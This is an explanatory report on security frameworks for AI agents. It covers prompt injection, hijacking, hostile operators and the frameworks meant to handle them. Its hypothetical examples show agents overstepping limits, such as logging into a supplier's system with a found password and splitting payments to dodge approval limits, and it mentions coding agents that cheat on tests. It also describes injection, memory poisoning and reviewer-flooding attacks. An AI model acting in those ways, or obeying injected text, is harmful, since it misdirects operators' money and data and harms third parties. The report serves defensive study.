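# Security frameworks for AI agents: attacks on agents and attacks by agents

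## What an AI agent is, and the two directions of attack

An AI agent is a language model in software that lets it use tools, keep memory and take many steps towards a goal. A chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an agent can search a database, write a file or send an email, then look at the result and carry on, often with nobody watching each step. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), a discussion paper from Singapore, lists agents that process insurance claims, write and test code, schedule shipments and reconcile invoices. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its task and permissions.

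A security framework is a published set of threats, controls or procedures that organisations use to secure a system. Frameworks for AI agents have to address two kinds of risk. Attackers can corrupt or steer an agent, and an agent can itself harm its operator or third parties. The two overlap because an attacker who gains control of an agent can use it to attack others.

### The working cycle

A hypothetical furniture company uses an agent to handle suppliers' invoices. The agent can read emailed invoices, query the company's ledger, send email and start payments. The company is the agent's operator, and the finance clerks who give it daily requests are its users. Suppliers are third parties, as is anyone else the agent might harm who neither runs nor uses it.

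When an invoice comes in, the software around the model assembles a text containing the company's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the invoice. The model reads this text and plans a next step, such as checking that the company ordered the chairs on the bill. It then calls a tool by writing a ledger query, which the software runs, adding the result to the text. The agent may also store a note for later, such as a supplier's change of address. The model then reads the updated text and plans another step, and the cycle repeats until the agent has paid the bill or sent the supplier a question about it.

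Instructions from the operator and the user enter this cycle at the reading step. Data, much of it written by strangers, enters at the same step and again after every tool call. The agent uses credentials (the passwords and access tokens for the ledger and the bank) when it calls a tool. The bank's computer receives a valid request from an authorised program, whatever text led the model to make it. Memory feeds the agent's own notes back into later rounds.

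Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, trace how one bad input can travel around this loop. It alters the model's reasoning, the resulting decision changes the memory or calls a tool, the tool changes something in the outside world, and the agent later observes that change and builds on it. They point out that many failures of a standalone model end at the generated text unless a person or another program acts on it. The furniture company's agent has no such stopping point, so a false note about a supplier's bank account could misdirect payments long after the agent read the invoice that planted it.

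### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a surname. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the resemblance misleads people. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so programmers could remove the cause of SQL injection with parameterised queries, which set the command in advance and make the engine treat everything that arrives afterwards as data.

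A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives a single run of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may comply. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training models to give real instructions priority or by marking off untrusted passages. But neither measure builds in the missing separation, and David C sees a good chance that prompt injection will never be properly fixed.

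In direct prompt injection the attacker is the user, who types the malicious instruction, while in indirect prompt injection it is whoever owns or supplies the outside material that contains it (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, *Agentic AI Security*, 2025). The indirect kind is the greater worry for the furniture company, since anyone with its email address can send text to the model. It is also largely specific to agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) sorted threats in the research literature by origin and classed 23 of 36 labels for injection as native to agents, mostly because a standalone model never reads the output of tools.

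### The confused deputy

Programs that misuse their authority on someone else's behalf are much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing information.

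Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and the user's, rather than to the code that wrote the output. The compiler could not specify which authority it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the output file, which would keep the two permissions separate.

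The invoice agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It has the company's authority over a ledger and a bank account, and it acts on text from people who lack that authority. Two recent papers apply the term to agents, with slightly different meanings. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), the attacker is a logged-in user who lacks a permission that the agent has. If *R* is the set of pairs specifying who may access what, the attack occurs when (user, resource) ∉ *R* but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*. For example, an employee asks for everyone's salary, and the agent provides it because it has access to the personnel database. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), the agent is manipulated through injected content: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

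Checking the user's permissions stops the salary request but not an invoice containing malicious instructions, because the clerk who asked the agent to process the mail is allowed to pay suppliers.

David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler at Tymshare became safe once its code specified the right authority for each write, but an agent's model chooses which authority to use, and for what, based on text that an attacker can write into. Capabilities can still limit what the agent reaches, but they can't ensure that it uses its access for the purpose the operator intended. Perplexity (2026), which runs agents for millions of users, similarly told the US government that agents change core assumptions about the separation of code from data and about the boundaries of authority.

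Ordinary defences may not detect an attack on an agent. *Securing Agentic AI* gives the example of an HR chatbot that answers questions from the company wiki. An attacker adds hidden text to a page on setting up laptops. When an employee later asks how to check a payslip, the bot reads that page and emails the payroll file to an outside address. The firewall raises no alarm because the bot used a legitimate email tool with valid credentials.

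### Two directions, three causes

A threat to an agent is an attempt to corrupt, steer or disable it. A threat from an agent is harm its actions may do to its operator, its users or outsiders, whoever or whatever caused those actions. Such harm can have three causes.

The chatbot example illustrates hijacking, in which an outsider steers an agent against its operator's wishes. Suppose a stranger sends the furniture company a small invoice with hidden instructions for the agent. The agent pays the stranger, then writes to every supplier in the ledger, in the company's name, asking them to confirm their bank details on a web page that the stranger controls. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "agent hijacking" as another name for indirect prompt injection. But outsiders can also hijack agents in other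 ways, such as through false entries in an agent's memory or a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that someone built into the model before the operator received it.

A fraudster can also run an agent directly instead of hijacking one. This attacker-operated agent might use the same software as the furniture company's, with the task of sending plausible invoices to a thousand firms and answering questions from their accounts departments. Defences against prompt injection don't help here because the agent is already doing what its operator wants, and the operator is unlikely to restrict its permissions. One remaining obstacle is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but that training seems to be less effective in this setting. *A Survey on Agentic Security* reports that models often refuse offensive tasks outright but complete them when they run as part of an agent.

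An agent can cause harm even when nobody intends any. Suppose a clerk at the furniture company asks the agent to clear all open invoices by Friday. One invoice lacks a delivery note, and the supplier isn't answering email. The agent finds a password in an old email thread, logs in to the supplier's order system, downloads the note and pays the bill. This is an uninstructed action, one that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, uses "uninstructed" in the same sense. The agent may have misunderstood what the user wanted, or imperfect training may have given it goals that nobody intended. *Securing Agentic AI* mentions coding agents that try to pass tests by cheating instead of doing the work.

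The term "prompt injection" can cover uninstructed actions as well as hijacking. Chhabra and colleagues include an "unintentional" form, in which a badly worded request happens to override the operator's rules. The mechanism resembles an attack, but this case belongs with the uninstructed actions because no adversary is involved.

Each cause can hurt different people. These are all hypothetical cases, built around an agent for invoices:

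| Cause | Harm to the operator | Harm to a user | Harm to a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | The agent pays a stranger | It forwards a clerk's private documents to the stranger | It sends fraudulent emails to suppliers |
| Hostile operator | None intended, since the operator is the attacker | A "free" bookkeeping agent copies the accounts of the firms that use it | It sends forged invoices to other companies |
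| Uninstructed action | It splits a large payment in two to stay under the approval limit | It deletes a clerk's unread mail to clear a backlog | It logs in to a supplier's system without permission |

Third parties have a practical disadvantage in all three rows. The furniture company can lower its agent's payment limit or switch the agent off, but a supplier can do neither and may not know that an agent wrote the email it received.

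Hijacking involves both directions of attack. The stranger attacks the agent with text that steers it, then uses the agent to attack others through the emails it sends. For the suppliers, the threat comes from an agent, even though the agent's operator is also a victim. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) includes a similar test scenario, in which an injected instruction tells the agent to send a personalised email to everyone the user has a meeting with, containing a link that an attacker could control.

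*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, states that whoever can influence an agent gains a sophisticated actor already inside the target's systems. It also holds that the vast majority of work on AI as an attacker would help if a model began to attack without anyone directing it. That is plausible for limits on what an agent can reach, because they work the same way whatever causes the attack. It is less plausible for filters that search incoming documents for injected text, because an attack that nobody directed may involve no such text.

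Official documents don't always cover all three causes. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), CAISI asked companies and researchers about adversarial attacks on agents, models with backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens security. These questions covered hijacking and uninstructed actions, but CAISI excluded hostile operators by expressly not seeking comments on the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

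### Four kinds of framework

The word "framework" covers documents with quite different jobs, and it makes little sense to fault one for lacking what another supplies.

A threat taxonomy classifies attacks. The NIST draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. An action that an agent takes without instruction has no attacker, so it has no obvious place in most of that scheme. Other taxonomies are broader. Chhabra and colleagues include both autonomous hacking by agents and prompt injection against them in the same classification.

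OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a well-known list of risks to applications built on language models, ranked by importance so that developers know where to start. David C notes that prompt injection ranks first.

Control catalogues list safeguards, and NIST's SP 800-53, which CAISI cites in its request, is a general catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. A typical safeguard is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs. For example, an agent that only checks invoices against orders does not need permission to pay them.

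An incident procedure sets out what people should do before, during and after a failure. The NIST, NSA and CISA guidance has five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Procedures of this kind can span both directions of attack. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers cyberattacks on AI systems together with harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the term in US federal documents of autumn 2026 for AI.)

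Suppose the furniture company discovers the payment to the stranger. With a taxonomy, its security staff can identify the attack as indirect prompt injection. A ranked list might have led them to expect it, and a control catalogue could have prompted them to require a clerk's signature on payments to new accounts. They need an incident procedure to settle who stops the agent, who calls the bank, and who warns the suppliers about the emails already sent in the company's name.

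## How attacks on AI and hacking by AI came to be studied separately

Until about 2025, the furniture company would have had to consult two separate literatures. Security engineers treated AI as another system to protect from intruders, while researchers at universities and AI companies measured how well language models could break into other systems. The division was reasonable at first because tricking a chatbot usually produced nothing worse than a bad answer, and the first models tested for hacking weren't very good at it.

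### Schemes for protecting AI systems

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg of Microsoft devised STRIDE, the oldest scheme still in use, in 1999 for people designing ordinary software. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering with data, repudiation (denying one's actions afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights that nobody granted). Designers diagram how data moves through their product and check each part for the six threats. The asset is the product and its data, and the attacker is anyone who can reach some part of it.

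A team that applied STRIDE to the invoice agent would find the forged supplier (spoofing) and the false note in the agent's memory (tampering). The team might well miss the case where the agent logs in to a supplier's system to finish its task by Friday, because that system isn't part of the product and there is no attacker.

ATLAS is specific to AI and is meant to protect machine-learning systems, including their training data, from adversaries who want to fool, corrupt or steal them. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, published a first version with Microsoft and other companies in 2020 and gave it its present name the following year. Its layout comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of what intruders do inside computer networks. Each column of the matrix covers one of the attacker's aims, from reconnaissance to the final damage, and lists the techniques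 that serve it. ATLAS also includes case studies of real attacks and of researchers' demonstrations.

OWASP's first list of risks for language models, from August 2023, was for developers who build applications on top of a model. Prompt injection came first, followed by risks such as poisoned training data, insecure plugins and theft of the model. The eighth entry, "excessive agency", concerned the damage an application can do because its developers gave the model too many functions, too many permissions or too much freedom to act unsupervised. It applied whether someone had tricked the model or the model had made a mistake, so a single entry covered both hijacking and uninstructed actions well before agents were common. But it was only one of ten entries, and its advice was for the application's owner.

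NIST published the first final version of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in January 2024. The taxonomy had four main classes of attack. Evasion attacks alter an input so that a trained model produces a wrong output. Poisoning attacks corrupt the training data or the model, and privacy attacks extract information about either. The fourth class, abuse attacks, applied to generative AI and included indirect prompt injection, such as the invoice with hidden instructions.

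These schemes differ in detail, but they mostly treat the AI system as the target of an attack. They barely cover cases such as a fraudster running his own agent.

### Tests of models as hackers

Research on hacking by AI also began before ChatGPT. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (Heckel, 2024), a Cambridge master's dissertation, describes earlier academic work that trained programs by trial and error in simulated networks. The programs could choose only from a fixed set of moves. Language models removed that limit because they can write any command.

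In early experiments, researchers ran GPT-3.5 in a loop to attack a deliberately vulnerable practice machine. With another system, PentestGPT, a human carried out the model's suggestions. HackingBuddyGPT covered the stage of an intrusion in which an attacker who already has an account on a Linux machine tries to gain greater permissions. In its tests, GPT-4 solved 75–100% of the tasks that involved files.

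Results depended heavily on the model. In tests on common website flaws, GPT-4 succeeded about 40% of the time, while Llama 2, a model anyone could download, failed. AutoAttacker, which divided an attack on a small network among several specialised agents, also worked only with GPT-4.

Heckel doubts some of the more striking claims. One team reported that its agents could exploit flaws that became public only after GPT-4's training data ended. But the agents had a web search tool, and the team kept its code private, so outsiders can't rule out that an agent looked up the answer. Other tests may understate what a model can do. Meta found that its Llama 3.1 models posed no risk of autonomous hacking, but it tested them in a single scenario with very basic software around the model. A low score in such a test may be due more to that software than to the model.

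AI developers wrote rules for themselves based on tests of this kind. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three use capability thresholds. The company tests its models for a dangerous ability, and if a model reaches a stated level, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it or, in some cases, developing it further.

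The first version of OpenAI's framework graded hacking ability as low, medium, high or critical. A model rated "high" could, for example, develop working attacks on well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. Google DeepMind set one level for models that could automate attacks on poorly defended organisations and another for models that could enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks. Anthropic's October 2024 policy listed cyber operations as an ability to keep investigating, but set no fixed threshold.

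The safeguards include training the model to refuse, watching accounts for misuse, and guarding the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief could use them to run the model without restrictions. These safeguards bind only the company that wrote the policy. Heckel was more worried about models that anyone can download, because users can remove the refusals and no company can see how they use the model afterwards.

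### Where the two sides failed to meet

Set side by side, the two literatures have almost nothing in common except the model:

| | Protecting AI systems | Assessing AI as a hacker |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The model, its training data and the application around it | Other people's computers and networks |
| Attacker | An outsider, a malicious user or a supplier of corrupted data | A person using the model, or the model working alone in a test |
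| Victim | The operator and its users | Third parties |
| Responsible party | Whoever builds or runs the application | The company that trained the model |

A hijacked agent that attacks a third party doesn't fit fully in either column. When the stranger's invoice makes the furniture company's agent write to suppliers, the victims belong in the right-hand column, but the party best placed to prevent the harm belongs in the left. An operator who followed the security lists would be protecting itself, and the suppliers would benefit only incidentally. The developer's tests wouldn't help much either, because they usually measure what a model can do for someone who wants it to hack, not how easily a stranger can take it over.

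Uninstructed actions fared little better. OpenAI's 2023 framework did track a model's ability to act autonomously, but as a separate category from hacking.

### "AI Agents Under Threat"

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents Under Threat*, extended the protective tradition to agents. They reviewed papers from January 2022 to April 2024 and traced the security problems to four "knowledge gaps":

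- **Users' inputs are unpredictable.** People give instructions over many turns and often leave things out. Some deliberately direct the agent to do something unsafe.
- **Internal execution is complex.** The agent rewrites prompts, plans and calls tools in a long chain, much of which nobody can observe, so problems may go undetected.
- **Operating environments vary.** An agent may behave differently on a developer's machine, on a remote server and in the physical world.
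- **Outside entities are untrusted.** Agents deal with tools, documents and other agents as if they were trustworthy, which leaves room for indirect prompt injection.

The first two gaps concern a single agent, and Deng and colleagues divide its threats among perception (what it reads), the "brain" (the model's reasoning) and action (its use of tools). The other two concern the agent's interactions with its environment, other agents and memory. This was an advance on a list of attacks on models. For example, it gives memory its own category, which is justified because attacks on memory can work with little poisoned data. In one experiment they cite, five poisoned entries in a database of a million were enough for attacks to succeed 90% of the time.

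They also include harm without an attacker. In one example, a user asks an agent to share confidential engineering notes with a colleague but leaves out the address, so the agent makes one up from the colleague's name and gives that address access. In another, an agent turns on a green light for pedestrians without checking whether cars also have a green light. The pedestrians are third parties as this report uses the term.

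But the survey is still mainly concerned with the agent's own security. Most entries in the threat model column of its literature overview are "malicious user", and the effects it records are mainly manipulated output, leaked data and poor performance. Where there is no adversary, the column often lists "LLM deployment" or "agent deployment", which doesn't identify anyone who could be responsible for a fix. The first gap mentions users who direct agents to run unsafe code, but the analysis makes little use of the separate research on hacking by models.

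Defences were limited. Deng and colleagues found that protections against backdoors covered the model but not the whole agent, and that researchers had rarely studied how to audit tools from outside suppliers. One system for protecting users' privacy needed 1,100 times as much computation as a standard agent and still didn't fully conceal people's identities.

### Prompt injection as a defence

If outside text can steer an agent, a defender can use the same weakness against a hostile agent. Heckel's August 2024 dissertation tested both this idea and the hacking ability of the latest models at the time.

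For the attacks, Heckel used nine old practice machines from HackTheBox, a training site for security specialists. An agent with a few standard hacking tools made three attempts on each machine with each of three models. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, broke in on 17 of its 27 attempts and reached the administrator's files on 11. The other two models were downloadable. Mistral Large 2 broke in 15 times and reached those files 8 times, while Llama 405B broke in 8 times and reached them 3 times. Heckel concluded that downloadable models had matched proprietary ones on simple attacks, which fits Mistral's results but overstates Llama's. The instructions openly described the agent as an AI for cyber operations, yet neither GPT-4o nor the hosted copy of Llama refused, and none of the services Heckel used sent a warning.

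For the defence, Heckel put a honeypot, a decoy machine that exists to attract intruders, next to a vulnerable machine. The honeypot's greeting contained text for the attacking agent to find when it scanned the network. One version told the agent that what it was doing was wrong, another gave it a command, and a third pointed it to a fake hacking tool that would open the attacker's own machine to the defender. Heckel ran each version three times per model, and then again after warning the agent that scan results might contain a prompt injection. The table gives the number of successes out of three:

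| Text on the honeypot | Llama 405B | Mistral Large 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to stop | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Appeal to stop, agent warned | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct command | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Direct command, agent warned | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fake hacking tool | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Fake hacking tool, agent warned | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Moral appeals to the model rarely worked, while deception that fitted the agent's goal often did. After a warning, GPT-4o recognized the direct command but was still deceived by the fake tool every time. Llama did better against the fake tool, partly because it stopped to inspect the file and ran out of steps. With three runs per cell, the differences between models could easily be due to chance, though the failure of moral appeals seems fairly reliable. Heckel also points out that if attackers script the early stages of an intrusion and use a model only later, the model might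 never encounter the planted text.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) had the same idea at about the same time. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, they built a system called Mantis, which plants its instructions only after a visitor has broken into a decoy, since the break-in is evidence that the visitor is hostile. Mantis can then lead the agent into an endless maze of fake folders, which wastes its operator's money, or trick it into giving the defender control of the attacker's machine. Mantis both stopped the attack and sabotaged the attacker over 95% of the time against agents running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

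Taking over the attacker's machine is a form of hacking back, and Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge the legal and ethical problems. They also note that a careful attacker can isolate the agent, leaving little to seize. The attacking machine may also belong to another victim whose agent was hijacked. If a stranger steers the furniture company's agent into a supplier's decoy, the supplier's counterattack hits the furniture company.

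The method also depends on a flaw that developers are trying to remove. Training a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads protects the invoice agent, but it also protects a fraudster's agent that runs on the same model. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly train models to resist injected instructions, and two of its authors were among those who pioneered this defence in 2024. The paper's new honeypots work without a successful injection. They require an agent to supply some text, for instance a written reason for a change, before giving it something it is looking for, such as a password. Defenders can then identify the model from the style of the writing, and from the name the agent states if the service asks for one. This technique picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. It doesn't stop an attack, but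 it could help defenders track the use of particular models across attacks.

Other recent work uses decoys without the hidden instructions. *Optional Traps* (2026) does this so that the defence does not depend on how a particular model responds to prompts. It also notes that few studies of deception against AI attackers include a control group with the same security but no decoys.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compares a defended website with an undefended one. A model plans fake pages and fake passwords for the site in advance. Once a visitor's behaviour marks it as an attacker, for example by using a fake password, a router sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the site. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of 40 real targets without the defence and 5 of 40 with it. ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies have used, compromised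 20 of 40 without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 new tasks, its successes fell from 15 to none.

The result for ARTEX on the new tasks is more convincing, because Roh and colleagues had designed the defence on the first 40 tasks with Opus 4.8 as the attacker. In about half of ARTEX's runs against the decoys, its attack worked on the copy instead of the real site. The real site therefore remains exposed to anything an attacker sends before the router identifies it, and an attacker who changes identity has to be identified again. Bait alone seems to be a weaker defence. AgentTrap, an earlier system that left the real target within reach, reduced the attackers' success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

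Attackers can also learn to look for decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a hacking agent that identified 97% of common honeypots when its prompt described the telltale signs, and 19% when it didn't.

### One map for both directions, June 2025

*Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025), which brought the two literatures together, also proposed honeypots. It reports on a workshop held by the security company Palo Alto Networks, the research institute RAND and the science funder Schmidt Sciences. It sorts the work under three headings: securing agents from outside compromise, securing what users entrust to their agents, and securing others from malicious agents. These correspond fairly well to hijacking, uninstructed actions and hostile operators.

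Under the first heading, Nichols and colleagues propose a "bill of materials" for each agent, listing its components and where they came from, so that an operator can tell whether a newly found flaw affects that agent. They want a common model of an agent's layers, like the one network engineers use, and a way for agents to prove their identities to each other. They also assume some attacks will succeed, so an agent that detects a serious problem should switch to a known safe state, as a self-driving taxi slows down and stops. Operators could also use disposable agents, copied from a clean template for a single job.

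The second heading covers protecting users from their own agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare health insurance policies. If the agent overlooks an important fact, it has done the job badly but was still pursuing the user's goal. It was not pursuing that goal if someone had set it up to favour one insurer, even if the user would have chosen the same policy anyway.

The proposals here include permissions that expire or cap the amount an agent can spend, automatic checks on code before an agent runs it, and lessons from how organisations guard against disloyal employees. Nichols and colleagues also want logs that the agent can't rewrite, which they think can be built with known techniques. It is harder to produce a log that is both reliable and short enough for a person to read, because summaries by language models still contain errors.

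The third heading covers all third parties, from banks to medical billing firms, not only critical infrastructure. Nichols and colleagues suggest using AI to find and remove software flaws before attackers find them. They also suggest standard tests of models' hacking ability, so that results from different developers can be compared. To detect hostile agents, they propose risk scores based on the tools an agent uses, "hunter" agents that look for rogue ones, and research into how stealthy an agent can be. They also want information about attacks to be shared. Databases such as ATLAS already collect cases, but companies have little incentive and no obligation to report them.

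The map is weak where the two literatures had not been connected. Nichols and colleagues limit the third heading to deliberate attacks and untrusted agents, and put misbehaviour by trusted agents under the second, where the aim is to protect the user. Containing the furniture company's agent would also protect the company's suppliers. But only the user's side can monitor and restrict the agent from the inside, and the report doesn't say what an operator owes to outsiders.

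The workshop left most of its proposed work to others. Nichols and colleagues label each proposal as an open problem or as a need for research, engineering or communication, but the workshop didn't rank them. Participants repeatedly asked for a shared, realistic environment in which to test agents, but nobody took on the job of building it. The organisers left several questions for later meetings, including how an attack by an agent would differ from one by a human, which security tasks are essential but unlikely to be profitable, and which tasks suit governments, universities, start-ups or the leading AI labs.

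## The first frameworks written for agents, 2025

By the time of that workshop, security specialists had begun to write frameworks specifically for agents. Three came out in 2025: MAESTRO in February, ATFAA and its companion SHIELD in the spring, and OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December. They share contributors and ideas. Ken Huang, who devised MAESTRO, helped write OWASP's guide to threat modelling for multi-agent systems, and ATFAA drew on both MAESTRO and OWASP's early list of threats. A gap common to all three may therefore reflect one community's assumptions rather than three independent judgements.

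### MAESTRO

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, presented MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Huang reviewed six older threat modelling methods, including STRIDE, and found that each was partly useful but that none adequately covered attacks on machine learning, agents that collude or compete with each other, or agents whose goals no longer match their purpose.

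MAESTRO divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers and lists threats for each:

| Layer | What it contains | Some of the threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | Theft of the model, backdoors, poisoned training data |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, document stores and the software that feeds them to the agent | Tampering, theft of data, poisoned documents |
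| 3. Agent frameworks | The toolkits that developers build agents with | Malicious code in a library, poor checks on inputs |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers or cloud service the agent runs on | Infected software packages, stolen computing power, intruders who move from machine to machine |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests and monitoring | Rigged benchmarks, falsified monitoring data, secrets that leak through logs |
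| 6. Security and compliance | Security controls, including AI agents that work as guards | Attacks that blind, evade or take over the guards |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The marketplace where agents meet users and other agents | Impersonation, manipulated goals, false listings and reviews |

Layer 6 cuts across all the others.

An analyst works through the layers in six steps. At the furniture company, the first step would be to assign every part of the invoice agent to a layer: the rented model to layer 1, the ledger and the agent's stored notes to layer 2, the software that calls its tools to layer 3, and so on. The second step is to go through each layer's threats and keep the ones relevant to the company, such as tampering with the notes on suppliers. Theft of the model is mostly the developer's problem. The third step is to look for threats that cross layers. The analyst then rates each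 threat by likelihood and impact, plans controls for the most serious ones, and finally puts those controls in place and revises the analysis as the system changes.

The third step, which covers attacks that cross layers, makes MAESTRO more than a checklist. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure at layer 4 and uses that access to plant data in the agent's store at layer 2, which corrupts the next update of the model at layer 1. At the furniture company, an intruder might use a corrupted library (layer 3) to read the ledger (layer 2), then impersonate a supplier's agent convincingly (layer 7). If three teams each examined only one of these layers, they could all rate their part of the attack as minor.

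MAESTRO's layers work well for locating an attack but are less helpful for identifying its cause. Huang lists unpredictable agents and misaligned goals among the gaps in older methods, yet nearly all the threats in MAESTRO's own lists come from an attacker. Most of the exceptions are problems such as bias, unexplained decisions and badly configured logs. The threat closest to an agent acting without instructions is the "goal misalignment cascade", in which one agent's distorted goals spread to others, but Huang's example of a cause is poisoned data. The rating step relies on a risk matrix that the post doesn't set out, so two analysts could rank the same threats quite differently.

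MAESTRO covers hostile operators somewhat better, because its layer 7 includes malicious agents that pose as legitimate services. That includes the "free" bookkeeping agent that copies its users' accounts, but not a fraudster's agent that only emails forged invoices, because that agent doesn't need to join a marketplace or connect to anyone else's system.

### ATFAA and SHIELD

Vineeth Sai Narajala and Om Narayan, who work at Amazon Web Services but wrote independently of it, proposed ATFAA in *Securing Agentic AI* (2025). The paper shares its title with the Singapore discussion paper but is a separate work. ATFAA, the "Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents", starts from the abilities that distinguish an agent from other software, such as planning and memory. It has nine threats in five domains. Each threat also has a STRIDE category, so that security teams can fit it into their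 existing work, and one or more defences from SHIELD:

| Domain | Threat | What the attacker does | STRIDE category | Main SHIELD defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture | T1. Reasoning path hijacking | Plants misleading information so that the agent reasons its way to a bad decision | Tampering | Heuristic monitoring |
| Cognitive architecture | T2. Objective function corruption and drift | Changes the agent's goals, at once or little by little | Tampering | Heuristic monitoring |
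| Temporal persistence | T3. Knowledge and memory poisoning, belief loops | Plants falsehoods that the agent stores and later treats as evidence | Tampering, information disclosure | Integrity verification |
| Operational execution | T4. Unauthorised action execution | Combines permitted steps into a forbidden result | Elevation of privilege | Segmentation, escalation control |
| Operational execution | T5. Computational resource manipulation | Sends requests that use up computing power | Denial of service | Segmentation |
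| Trust boundary | T6. Identity spoofing and trust exploitation | Poses as a trusted user or agent | Spoofing | Escalation control, segmentation, integrity verification |
| Trust boundary | T7. Human-agent trust manipulation | Misleads people through the agent's confident advice | Spoofing | Decentralised oversight |
| Governance circumvention | T8. Oversight saturation | Floods reviewers with trivial alerts | Denial of service | Decentralised oversight |
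| Governance circumvention | T9. Governance evasion and obfuscation | Hides who did what, or stays below the level that sets off an alarm | Repudiation | Logging immutability, heuristic monitoring |

The initials of the six defences spell SHIELD. Segmentation puts barriers between the agent's tools, data and running environments. Heuristic monitoring compares the agent's behaviour with its normal pattern, and integrity verification uses cryptographic checks to detect tampering with the agent's code, model or memory. Escalation control grants extra permissions only when a task needs them. Logging immutability keeps records that nobody can rewrite, and decentralised oversight spreads approval and monitoring over several people or systems.

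ATFAA improves on STRIDE mainly by considering how attacks develop over time. Suppose someone adds a false bank account number for a supplier to the invoice agent's notes. The agent pays into that account and logs the payment as successful. A month later, it finds the log entry and treats it as confirmation that the account is right. Narajala and Narayan call this a belief loop and rate the difficulty of detecting it as "extreme".

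Oversight saturation is another useful addition, since many defences for agents depend on people to approve unusual actions. An attacker could send the furniture company hundreds of invoices with tiny discrepancies until the clerks approve everything without looking. ATFAA's one main defence against this is decentralised oversight, but an attacker might tire out the extra reviewers too. Narajala and Narayan also suggest adjusting the threshold for human review to the risk of each action, which seems more promising.

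The evidence behind ATFAA is thin. Narajala and Narayan relied on published research, their own analysis and comments from seven specialists, so their ratings of likelihood, impact and difficulty of detection are expert opinion. They rate the likelihood of T7 as "very high", although their scale stops at "high". They call for tests against working agents.

They also give little space to uninstructed action. They acknowledge that an agent might misuse a tool unintentionally, but none of the nine threats is about that. T2 includes gradual drift in an agent's goals, but they attribute it to manipulated feedback or similar interference. SHIELD's stated purpose is to reduce "enterprise exposure", meaning the operator's own risk. Some of its defences could still help outsiders. Segmentation, for example, could keep the invoice agent out of a supplier's order system whether the agent had been hijacked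 by a stranger or was trying to meet a deadline.

### OWASP's ten entries

OWASP's list has circulated the most widely of the three. OWASP (2025) published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December as a "clear starting point" for people who build and defend agents. More than 100 people contributed to the list, which took over a year, according to OWASP's press release (2025). The list belongs to a larger set of OWASP documents that includes threat modelling with MAESTRO, according to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026). Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario introduced the ten entries at the launch in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, and Sotiropoulos (2026) gave an example of each in a set of slides, *Agentic Security*.

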